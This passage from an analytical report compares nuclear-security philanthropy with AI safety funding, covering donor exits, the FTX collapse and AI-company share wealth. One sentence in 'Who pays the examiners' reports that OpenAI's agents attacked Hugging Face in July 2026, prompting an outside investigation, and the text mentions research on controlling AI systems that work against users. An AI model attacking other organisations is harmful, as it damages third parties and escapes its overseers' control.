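ORS Impact advised the Hewlett Foundation to track smaller gains, such as better relationships with decision makers and organisations that can respond quickly when a chance comes. Hewlett adopted the evaluators' comparison with an iceberg, in which a new treaty is the visible tip and the preparatory work is under water. The advice is sensible, but a board that accepted good relationships as proof of success could keep funding a useless programme indefinitely. According to the Wilson Center, the evidence that foundations influence policy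 is "often fragmentary", so boards can reasonably doubt their nuclear grants.

AI safety donors will have the same trouble. They can count papers, or check whether a company adopted a test that a grantee designed, but a year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that their grants prevented one.

### How much more the others must give

If a donor that supplies a share s of a field's money leaves, the remaining donors, who supply 1 − s, must increase their giving by a fraction s/(1 − s) to restore the old total.

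| Share that leaves | Increase needed from the rest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | Hewlett, compared with all foundation grants on weapons in 2009 |
| 25% | 33% | W. Alton Jones, at $10 million of $40 million |
| 30% | 43% | W. Alton Jones, at $12 million of $40 million |
| 32% | 47% | MacArthur, using Toma's figures |
| 45% | 82% | MacArthur, by its own reported estimate |

To replace a departing funder, the remaining funders must raise their giving by a percentage that grows faster than the departing funder's share. A 45 percent share is 1.4 times as large as a 32 percent share, but replacing it requires a percentage increase 1.75 times as large.

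The two estimates of MacArthur's share differ partly because they use different totals. Toma's 32 percent is a share of all private giving on nuclear issues, while the 45 percent is reportedly a share of a narrower total that covers only philanthropic money for civil society groups, mainly American ones.

Estimates of MacArthur's yearly giving also differ. Toma estimates $15 million for 2014 to 2020, and Inside Philanthropy estimates around $20 million since 2015. Both fit the $100.8 million total that MacArthur reports, which averages $14.4 million a year over seven calendar years or $20.2 million over five. The programme's grants ran for a little under six years, which gives about $17.7 million a year. If MacArthur gave $20 million a year and the other donors gave the $32 million that Toma's figures imply, MacArthur's share was 38 percent.

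The share also depends on the year. Total private giving fell sharply after 2018, so a donor's share would have risen even if its grants had stayed the same. For 2020, $15 million would be 45 percent of Manifold's total of $33.5 million. That may be a coincidence, since MacArthur's giving that year could have been above or below its average.

Even a small increase in giving can be difficult for a foundation that intends to last forever. American foundations must pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets each year, and many pay out little more than that to preserve their endowments. At that rate, permanently replacing $15 million a year takes $300 million of assets not committed to other programmes. Most boards have already promised their yearly payout to other causes, so they would have to cut something else to give more to nuclear work.

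### Who filled the gaps

When W. Alton Jones dissolved, the head of the Association of Small Foundations told The Hook that there were 59,000 foundations and "no shortage of funds to support good causes". Loren Renz of the Foundation Center, which studied grantmaking, said that grants on nuclear proliferation required highly specialised staff, and that few foundations had any. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lost its third-largest funder, which had given it $300,000 over two years. Its publisher expected replacing the money to take a while.

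The Nuclear Threat Initiative soon brought in more money than W. Alton Jones had taken out, but for different work.

Longview Philanthropy was the main new donor after MacArthur's announcement. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants, to help lead a programme that it expected would give about $10 million a year. Toma's forecast that the field would lose only about $5 million a year assumed that Longview would give that much and that every other donor would keep giving as before.

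The second assumption was doubtful because total private giving had been falling since 2018. The 2025 consortium has a budget of about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur had given annually by Toma's count, though the consortium's members also make grants separately. The Carnegie Corporation of New York now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security.

MacArthur paid for a second evaluation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), to find out how its last phase had gone. The evaluators spoke to 68 people in 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024. They also reviewed grant reports and publications. About half of the interviewees were grantees, and the rest were mostly outside experts and other funders.

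MacArthur gave the largest share of the money, $12.8 million, as flexible support to ten organisations it considered essential to the field. All ten took steps to raise new money, and nearly half secured at least some. The evaluators rated this "good progress", the highest mark on their scale, though the rating seems to reflect effort more than results. Most of the ten doubted they could go on working as they had, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. Some were still spending MacArthur's money when they said this, so the full effect came later.

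Another $12.9 million went to bringing new people into the field, questioning the theory of deterrence, and studying nuclear power as an answer to climate change. The evaluators found less progress there and noted that two years was too short to produce much rigorous research. These grants also started work that would soon need other donors, when existing organisations were already short of them. MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a foundation should make a concrete exit plan at the start and explain it clearly.

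### Projects and general support

A dollar that an organisation can spend as it likes is worth more than one tied to a project, but the replacement formula counts them equally. Benedict wrote in 2004 that foundations were giving fewer unrestricted grants for general operating support and more grants for single projects lasting one to three years. She warned that this could leave an organisation "hollowed out" and less able to raise money in future.

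Suppose a think tank runs five projects that cost $200,000 each, and spends another $250,000 on rent, accounting, fundraising and its director's salary. If each project grant allows an extra 10 percent for these shared costs, the grants cover $100,000 of them and leave $150,000 unpaid. The think tank can cover the rest from general support if it has any. Otherwise it can lay off its fundraiser or spend less on accounting, which will make the next round of grants harder to win. Meanwhile, it may look busy and fully funded because all five projects have money.

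Benedict saw another drawback of short grants in the time staff spend writing proposals and reports for each one. Foundations that wanted measurable results also pushed each group to show that its work was distinctive, so even very small organisations resisted merging, although the field's income was falling and a merger would have let them share an office and an accountant.

The nuclear funders that left were among the better sources of general support. Grantees told ORS Impact that Hewlett was rare among nuclear funders in providing it. One grantee used a Hewlett grant to employ a half-time communications officer, who recruited other organisations to the New START campaign. MacArthur's $400,000 to the Arms Control Association was also general support. The association had a budget of $1.6 million and the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, so at its average cost per employee, the grant paid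 for nearly three of them. Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that his organisation would lose $335,000 a year.

By the formula, the Arms Control Association's other supporters had to give a third more to replace MacArthur's funding. If they gave all of it for new projects, the association's total income would fully recover, but it would have more work and would have lost the grant that paid for its basic costs.

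### The collapse of FTX

AI safety lost a large donor within days in November 2022. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his exchange, FTX, had started the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on long-term dangers, including AI and pandemics. The fund hoped to give at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $160 million by September. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

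The collapse also affected the nuclear field. Five months earlier, Toma had praised Bankman-Fried for understanding how much political power matters. The Future Fund's published list of grants included $15 million for Longview's grantmaking, part of it on nuclear weapons policy. Longview, one of the donors expected to replace MacArthur, had therefore been relying on FTX.

Grantees lost money they had been promised and the much larger sums they had hoped for, since the fund had talked of granting as much as $1 billion in a year. Some also had to worry about money they had already received, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover earlier gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the field, agreed to return about $27 million, and the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, gave back a grant of $1.25 million. The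 nuclear funders' exits did no harm of this kind. W. Alton Jones promised to honour its existing commitments even though it closed without warning.

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest remaining donor, at first paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks. It then invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, but raised its standard for new grants. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held much of his wealth in Meta shares, which lost nearly two thirds of their value in 2022. After W. Alton Jones closed, the nuclear field's remaining foundations were also poorer just as their grantees needed more from them.

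Money for AI safety recovered much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and public interest in AI rose sharply. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The field's total funding probably passed its old level within about two years. Manifund lists $1 billion for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 2026. That is more than six times what the Future Fund had committed in 2022, though neither sum is for AI alone. The later money did not help researchers who lost their grants in 2022 and took other jobs.

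The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so few organisations had come to depend on it as the Arms Control Association had on MacArthur. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also intended to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes, which gave them more room to increase their giving than a foundation trying to preserve its endowment. The nuclear field had gained a similar donor, Ted Turner, in 2001, but had none when MacArthur left.

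The recovery from FTX's collapse left AI safety relying more heavily on one large donor. If a donor that supplies half of a field's money leaves, the others have to double their giving to replace the lost money.

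## AI safety money that comes from AI companies' own value

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, gives away a fortune that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna made from Facebook. Many of the donors who may join them made their money from AI, including Anthropic's founders and employees and the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. If they do, the field's income would rise and fall with the value of the companies it examines. The main nuclear risk funders did not depend on the industry they examined, since MacArthur's wealth came from insurance and Carnegie's from steel.

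### Who pays now

Manifund lists 13 funders in its 1 November 2026 edition. Some of the 2026 figures are grants that funders have announced, and others are targets from job advertisements.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Its allocation to all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
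| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A job advertisement; more than $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
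| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | The organisers' estimate for their first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Mixed |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

Coefficient's billion is 54 percent of the 2026 total. Its share was 72 percent in 2025, so funding is becoming less concentrated if the other funders meet their targets. If Coefficient left, the others would still have to raise their giving by 117 percent to replace its money.

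The $1 billion figure is probably too high for AI alone. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient is on track to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, and that roughly half is for global health charities. The other half has to cover the rest of its dozen or so causes. Manifund's notes identify about $527 million of AI and related grants that Coefficient had made or announced in 2026 by the start of November. These include $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Using the $527 million total, Coefficient's share is 38 percent. Because that total doesn't cover the whole year, the true share probably lies between 38 percent and the share implied by $1 billion.

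Some of the money also appears twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants and is one of the five smaller funders. These overlaps are small compared with the total, but listing the funders separately also obscures how much comes from one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round of 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the rest. Moskovitz also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors use the same panel of evaluators. If those gifts are in addition to Coefficient's billion, he and Tuna account for 56 percent of the total.

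Some of this older technology money is also tied to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Macroscopic (under an earlier name) and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt invested in it. It is hard to tell how much of that stock they still hold, or how much of the $1.85 billion already depends on what AI companies are worth.

### What the companies spend themselves

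AI companies may spend more on safety than all these donors together, but no reliable public total exists. The sums they give to outside researchers are easier to find, and most are small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The fund distributed most of that by the end of 2025, announced no new grants in 2026 and now appears to be winding down. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, which is $10 million in less than every hour and a half. Nvidia has promised $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but as computing time over five years rather than cash.

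Most company money pays for the companies' own researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because the work has both commercial value and public benefit. This suggests part of the spending will last, since a company in trouble would keep paying for research that customers value. It would have less reason to protect research that might show a model is too dangerous to sell.

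OpenAI has already dropped one safety commitment. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left.

Pressure on this funding could come from Anthropic's losses and spending commitments. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, so it can meet its payments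 for now.

Laying off safety researchers would do little to cover bills of that size. A team of 300, at a full cost of $1 million each, would come to $300 million a year, less than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. A company short of money would more likely cut their share of computing power, because chips running safety experiments can't serve customers at the same time. Outsiders wouldn't see that cut in a budget or a headcount.

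Outside shareholders can't force such a cut at Anthropic. Its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders could still make the cut themselves if they thought falling behind a competitor would be worse.

### The money still to come

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. OpenAI had not listed by then, but it is expected to be the next big AI company to do so, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Because the shares now trade publicly, the value of every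 gift promised in Anthropic shares changes daily.

The largest pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a later valuation of $221.5 billion. The foundation plans to commit at least $1 billion in about a year, mostly to causes other than AI safety. Even Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety is only a quarter of $1 billion. Manifund lists the foundation's priorities as curing diseases, "AI resilience" and support for civil society. AI resilience also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people, so research on model safety is only part of one programme among several.

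Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price in October. A month later the Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion, using the price at which Anthropic sold its shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients of their gifts. Cornell had a firmer agreement with Ford about its peace studies programme, but never paid the yearly sum it owed.

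In October 2026 the company also created the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and gave it 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the total. Anthropic has suggested that the fund could make large gifts to established charities, pay groups of people directly, and help workers who lose their jobs to AI. The company says its safety research will stay in-house, so the fund has no obligation to spend money on safety. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for payments.

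About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme to donate shares. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. The news site TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add $53 billion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, employees and institutions told TechCrunch to expect much of this money to go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good. Effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, so safety would get only part of the money.

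| Source | Approximate value | Likely use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion (2025) to $221.5 billion (2026) | Mostly health and other causes | OpenAI has not listed |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Undecided | Not legally binding; shares locked for up to a year |
| Employees' gifts and company match | $66 billion at $83 a share | AI safety, global health and others | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |
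| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at $83 a share | Charities, direct payments, displaced workers | No timetable; the company decides |

The employees' money is therefore the smallest of the four pools but the most likely to reach safety groups soon. It may still take years, because many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

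### From hundreds of billions to a few

The most quoted estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10 percent a year would come to about $37 billion, and she thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, has put the new giving at roughly $40 billion a year if both companies go public. His figure closely follows Ransohoff's, so it is not independent confirmation.

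Her estimate covers giving to every cause, from malaria to universities. It also uses a payout rate of 10 percent a year, twice the roughly 5 percent that American foundations must pay out. Share prices would have to rise by about 11 percent a year to keep giving at $37 billion. With no growth, the $370 billion would shrink to $129 billion after ten years (370 × 0.9^10), and yearly giving would fall to $13 billion.

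Chuzeville modelled funding for AI safety alone. The model starts from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and $78.3 billion of founders' wealth, and leaves out employees and all existing donors. It then applies assumptions about when owners can sell, how much they pay out each year and what share goes to AI safety, strictly defined. In the main scenario, funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. The founders supply $3.68 billion of that and the OpenAI Foundation $3.17 billion.

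Those figures generously assume that the founders give 4.7 percent of their pool to safety every year. That would take a 10 percent annual payout with nearly half going to safety, or a 5 percent payout with almost all of it going to safety. The figures also assume that the OpenAI Foundation gives safety 1.4 percent of its pool a year, nearly 13 times the roughly 0.1 percent that Manifund estimates for 2026.

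If the foundation stayed at $250 million a year, and the founders paid out 5 percent and gave a quarter of that to safety, the yearly total would be about $1.2 billion. That is less than a fifth of the main scenario, even though no donor would have broken a promise. Updating the model for Anthropic's listing puts the founders' pledges at $112 billion and, with everything else unchanged, raises the yearly total to $8.4 billion. This wide range supports Chuzeville's description of the model as a scenario rather than a forecast.

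Chuzeville also doubts that the field could use so much money at first. In the model, a shortage of good people and projects means safety groups can spend only $920 million well in 2028, and about $20 billion builds up unspent before they catch up in 2033. The 2028 limit looks too low, though. Manifund's total for 2026 is already twice as high, partly because it counts more kinds of work.

The shortage of people to choose the grants may be more serious. Manifund counts the equivalent of 140 full-time staff across its 13 funders, including people in operations, or about $13 million of grants per person. Giving away another $6.84 billion with the same staff would add $49 million per person. At the OpenAI Foundation, Manifund could find three people named as working on AI resilience, or $83 million per person.

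### If valuations fell by 60 percent

A fall of this size after a listing would not be very unusual. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a repost of a CBS News report, cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the biggest listings ever, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year. A fall from an early peak would hurt donors less than the same percentage fall from the offering price. If Anthropic's shares halved from their opening price of $111.50, they would be worth about $56, a third below the $83 that new investors paid in the offering. A 60 percent fall from $83 would leave them at about $33.

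The nuclear field lost funding when a major donor's shares fell. Ted Turner held most of his wealth in AOL Time Warner, whose shares lost more than three quarters of their value between mid-2001 and mid-2002. That was probably the main reason yearly funding for his Nuclear Threat Initiative halved between 2001 and 2003.

AI safety funding's direct exposure to AI companies' value looks modest today. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the only large item in the 2026 total that clearly comes from AI shares, and losing 60 percent of it would cut the total by 8 percent. The exposure would be much larger if Chuzeville's $6.84 billion arrived. Suppose that by then other donors are giving $1.6 billion a year, about what they give now, and that they hold steady while the AI donors cut new grants by 60 percent, in line with their wealth. The AI donors might make one-year grants, or three-year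 grants with a third up for renewal each year.

| | One-year grants | Three-year grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $8.4 billion | $8.4 billion |
| First year after | $4.3 billion (−49%) | $7.1 billion (−16%) |
| Second year after | $4.3 billion (−49%) | $5.7 billion (−32%) |
| Third year after | $4.3 billion (−49%) | $4.3 billion (−49%) |

The three-year grants give organisations two years to find other donors or shrink without sudden dismissals, though they don't prevent the fall. The AI donors would pay out about $4.1 billion more over the three years than with one-year grants. They could afford this, since it is a little over 3 percent of what their shares would still be worth, but they would have to sell two and a half times as many shares as they had expected for each dollar of an old grant. A foundation that sets its budget by its average wealth over three years spends in the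 same pattern without making three-year grants.

Even after the fall, the total would still be more than twice what the field expects to receive in 2026. Whether a 49 percent fall is a disaster therefore depends on how fast groups have expanded. If Chuzeville is right that they could not spend most of the money at first, the cut would come out of unspent money and few people would lose their jobs. If they had hired as if $8.4 billion a year would continue, the cut would repeat the effects of FTX's collapse on a much larger scale. Assuming that other donors hold steady is also optimistic, because Moskovitz's fortune depends on technology shares, which might well fall along with those of AI companies.

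Foundations as a group came through the last big fall in technology shares fairly well. Between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by a third. American foundations' assets fell by only about a tenth, by the Foundation Center's count, and their yearly giving stayed at around $30 billion. New gifts made up for some of the losses, and most large foundations also owned bonds and property. But the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which held most of its wealth in shares of Hewlett-Packard and a company spun off from it, lost more than half its assets, cut its grants and laid off staff.

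AI donors are in Packard's position until they sell their shares. They could protect their giving by diversifying once their lock-ups end, which for Anthropic's founders could be as late as November 2027. Selling quickly would be difficult because the founders' pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares, more than Anthropic sold in the largest listing in history, and a rush to sell would push the price down. Some founders may also prefer to keep their shares because they expect the price to rise or fear that a large sale would look like a loss of confidence.

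### A fund that grows with the danger

There is a good argument for holding on to the shares. If AI companies do well, their systems will probably be more capable and more dangerous, and donors who own part of them will have more to give when it is most needed. Some philanthropists call this mission hedging. Anthropic has built a version of it into its fund by letting the board add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in value above a baseline. TechCrunch reports that the baseline is the $83 offer price. If the shares rose 50 percent to $124.50, the fund could grow from 5 to 7 percent of the company, and its value from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

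Nuclear donors had no comparable source of money. MacArthur's endowment grew with the stock market, regardless of relations between Washington and Moscow. A donor whose wealth tracked the size of nuclear arsenals would have had more to give in the early 1980s and less in the 1990s, so the fall in its giving would have followed the danger more closely.

The hedge works only while the money rises and falls with the danger. A serious accident could lead governments to restrict AI companies, which would lower their share prices even as the case for safety work grew stronger. TNW makes this point about the cost of auditing AI. Competition could also drive down the price of AI until the leading companies earned little, even as dangerous abilities spread to many cheaper models. Investors might decide that the companies had borrowed too much to build data centres, as some already fear, while the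 models kept improving. A plateau in AI progress would lower valuations but leave today's systems in use. In each case, giving would fall for reasons that had little to do with whether people were safe.

### Who pays the examiners

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on site. Redwood could take part partly because Coefficient had given it $36.6 million the previous November. That money came mostly from a Facebook fortune, so Redwood's main donor had little reason to care whether the report hurt OpenAI's value.

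The next such investigation might depend on the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about a quarter of OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that the foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board. The foundation's stake is worth $221.5 billion, so a finding that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation $2.2 billion, nearly nine times what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety in 2026. The foundation's staff might fund the investigators anyway, but both the investigators and anyone judging their credibility would know how much the foundation stood to lose.

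Donors can change a field without giving orders, because they fund people whose thinking they find persuasive. People who helped to build Anthropic are likely to find technical research on making powerful AI safe more persuasive than a campaign to stop building it. Nonprofits also "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is", Sarah Wolfolds, who studies them at Cornell, told The New Indian Express. A group that thinks Anthropic should close may survive on small gifts from elsewhere, but it would be competing for staff and attention with groups that have many times its budget.

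The legal form of Anthropic's fund adds to the problem. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, as a private foundation must. Wolfolds points out that Anthropic therefore controls the fund's decisions and chooses what to disclose. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's work and not to use its shares for lobbying or political gifts. The promise stops the fund from buying political influence, but also from paying groups to lobby for stricter laws. Anthropic makes gifts of that kind from its ordinary budget, including $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic can stop funding such campaigns when a proposed safeguard would hurt it.

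Some features of the new money have the opposite effect. A large part of it will come from Anthropic's employees, and thousands of people choosing separately are harder to influence than one foundation's board. Some will fund critics of their former employer. Donors who have already given up their shares don't profit if a grantee keeps quiet about the company, although they may still care about it and the people there. The field has long depended on one couple's judgement. With a second and third source of large grants, a group that Coefficient had turned down could apply elsewhere.

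Political opponents can use the connection against safety groups whether or not it affects any grant. Olson reports that the Trump White House has attacked effective altruism, and that a former official there mocked an old blog post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared how bad adult and infant deaths are. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a competitor to Anthropic, said that Anthropic should give its shares directly to the public. An official who dislikes a safety group's findings could point to the source of its money instead of responding to the findings. That tactic would not work against Astralis, which refuses money from major AI companies and their employees and has no dominant donor. But Astralis expects to raise only about $100 million in 2026, around 5 percent of the field's total.

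Coefficient sometimes supports AI safety by investing in companies. In October 2026 it announced that by default it would keep no stake in them and would give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. It said its grants for AI policy should be free of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. If the companies became very valuable, the gain would pay for nets and would not increase what Coefficient could spend on AI safety.

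## How a field loses its experts

When a field's funding falls, some of its people leave and fewer newcomers replace them. Funding can recover within a year if one rich donor appears, as happened in the nuclear field in 2001. Expertise returns more slowly, because somebody has to recruit and train each new person.

### A simple model of expert numbers

The number of experts next year equals the number this year, minus those who leave, plus the newcomers funding pays for. As an illustration, suppose a field has 100 experts. Each year 8 percent retire or change career, and funding brings in eight newcomers, so the total holds steady. If funding halves permanently, it brings in only four newcomers a year. The number of experts after t years is then 50 + 50 × 0.92^t, which gives 83 after five years and 72 after ten, and eventually settles at 50.

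If donors restore the money in year ten, the field is still 12 experts short in year 20. Recovery is as slow as decline because both depend on the same yearly turnover. Donors could speed up recovery by paying for more than eight newcomers a year, if enough experienced people remained to teach them.

Training adds a further delay. The last column of the table assumes that a newcomer needs five years to become an expert and that donors keep paying for everyone already in training.

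| Year | Funding halved for good | Restored in year 10 | Restored in year 10, with five years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 83 | 83 | 100 |
| 10 | 72 | 72 | 83 |
| 15 | 64 | 81 | 72 |
| 20 | 59 | 88 | 81 |

Because of the training delay, a donor who checked on the field in year five would see no harm from the cut. If a donor restored the money in year ten, the field would still lose another 11 experts before the first new trainees qualified.

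The model underestimates losses at organisations that depend on grants. In the version with no training delay, 83 people remain after five years on half the original funding, so each would have to cost 40 percent less than before. That could work where universities or governments pay the salaries and grants pay only for training, but a think tank would have to dismiss people. If the share leaving each year rose from 8 to 12 percent, the field would have 69 experts after five years and 52 after ten.

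The field also gets older. The share of its experts who joined within the past ten years falls from 57 percent before the cut to 39 percent ten years after it.

### Harvard's fellows

Doty and Bundy wanted the Harvard centre that Ford funded in 1973 to train successors to the first arms control experts. It started with 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows and had more than 400 research fellows over the next 25 years, or about 16 a year. In the model, 16 newcomers a year would sustain a field of 200 experts, or 100 if half the fellows went on to other work. The centre also covered other parts of science and international affairs, so not all of its fellows were nuclear experts, but one centre could evidently supply a good part of a small field's experts.

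Joseph Nye, a political scientist who helped lead Harvard's work on avoiding nuclear war in the 1980s, told Harvard Kennedy School that training younger scholars was "perhaps the most important thing we did". One became ambassador to NATO, another undersecretary of defence and a third deputy secretary of state. The school was celebrating its own record, and people who win places at Harvard might have reached high office anyway. But the examples show how long training can take to produce senior officials. Daniel Poneman started as an undergraduate research assistant at Harvard in 1975, was coordinating proliferation policy at the White House 15 years later, and became deputy secretary of energy under President Obama.

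Nye left Harvard for posts in the State Department and the Pentagon, and came back after each. "The clearest way of carrying an idea into a government is inside a skull", he said. Moving between universities and government also kept experts in the field, since officials who lost their jobs when a new president arrived had somewhere to work until the next president took office.

Matthew Bunn, who runs Harvard's nuclear project, says that after the Cold War people thought the problem was over and pushed nuclear experts to the margins of serious foreign policy discussion. That loss of influence would not have appeared in any headcount, but it may have discouraged newcomers, because an ambitious graduate in 1995 could see that the important jobs were elsewhere.

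In January 2004 Benedict wrote that the supply of leaders in arms control "seems thin" and that the environmental and human rights movements had more energetic ones. This was an impression rather than a count, but she was writing 12 years after the Soviet collapse, about when people who joined the field in the early 1990s should have been taking over.

One remedy was MacArthur's scheme for university posts in security. A permanent post protects expertise better than a fellowship because its holder can keep working and teaching after the donor leaves. The foundation also supported senior scientists who advised the State Department and set up a centre in Washington to give policymakers technical advice.

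The Belfer family endowed Harvard's centre, now called the Belfer Center, in 1997. Few other organisations in the field have an endowment on that scale. By its own count, the centre held more than 60 events on nuclear security and strategic stability in 2025, well up on the year before. Steven Miller, who arrived as a postdoctoral fellow in 1977, still directs one of its programmes.

### The brain drain that nobody counted

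In a 2022 report, when MacArthur was about to leave, Toma had "very high confidence" that its exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". But she listed whether experts would move to other fields among her key uncertainties in the same report, so she was less sure than "very high confidence" suggests. She also argued that recreating a field from scratch is much harder than keeping one going, as the model implies.

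The field was weak before MacArthur left. Rohlfing, the head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, described it as already "small, fragile and declining". After FTX collapsed, Longview's nuclear programme, which Toma had counted on to fill much of the gap, had only around $500,000 to give in 2023.

The best evidence of what followed is the evaluation of MacArthur's last grants, which reports that nearly half of the main organisations had found some new money. That doesn't look like a sudden collapse, but the evaluation's interviews ended in July 2024, too early to show the full effect, and it doesn't include how many people left.

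MacArthur had spent $5.5 million on 13 grantees to bring new people into the field, and some of those people found jobs there. But a few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently arrived were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers had trouble establishing themselves (MacArthur Foundation).

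The model predicts an ageing field with few newcomers after a long shortage of money. The field would look the same if senior people simply held on to the good jobs, and the interviews can't show which explanation is right, so Toma's prediction remains unproven. If she is right, the largest effect would come in the 2030s, when the leaders retire and the people who should replace them have spent ten years doing something else.

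### Staff cuts in 2025

The US government was short of nuclear staff even before the Trump administration began its cuts. The National Nuclear Security Administration has about 1,800 federal staff, who oversee more than 55,000 contractor employees. Its head told Congress in 2023 that the agency had few applicants and high turnover, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

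On 13 February 2025 the administration dismissed up to 350 of those staff (The Hill's *Trump administration reverses nuclear agency firings* (2025)). By late the next evening the agency's acting director had withdrawn all but 28 of the dismissals (the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025)). The Energy Department claimed it had let go fewer than 50 people, most of them in administrative jobs. A week later NNSA (2025) told Senator Edward Markey that the number was 27.

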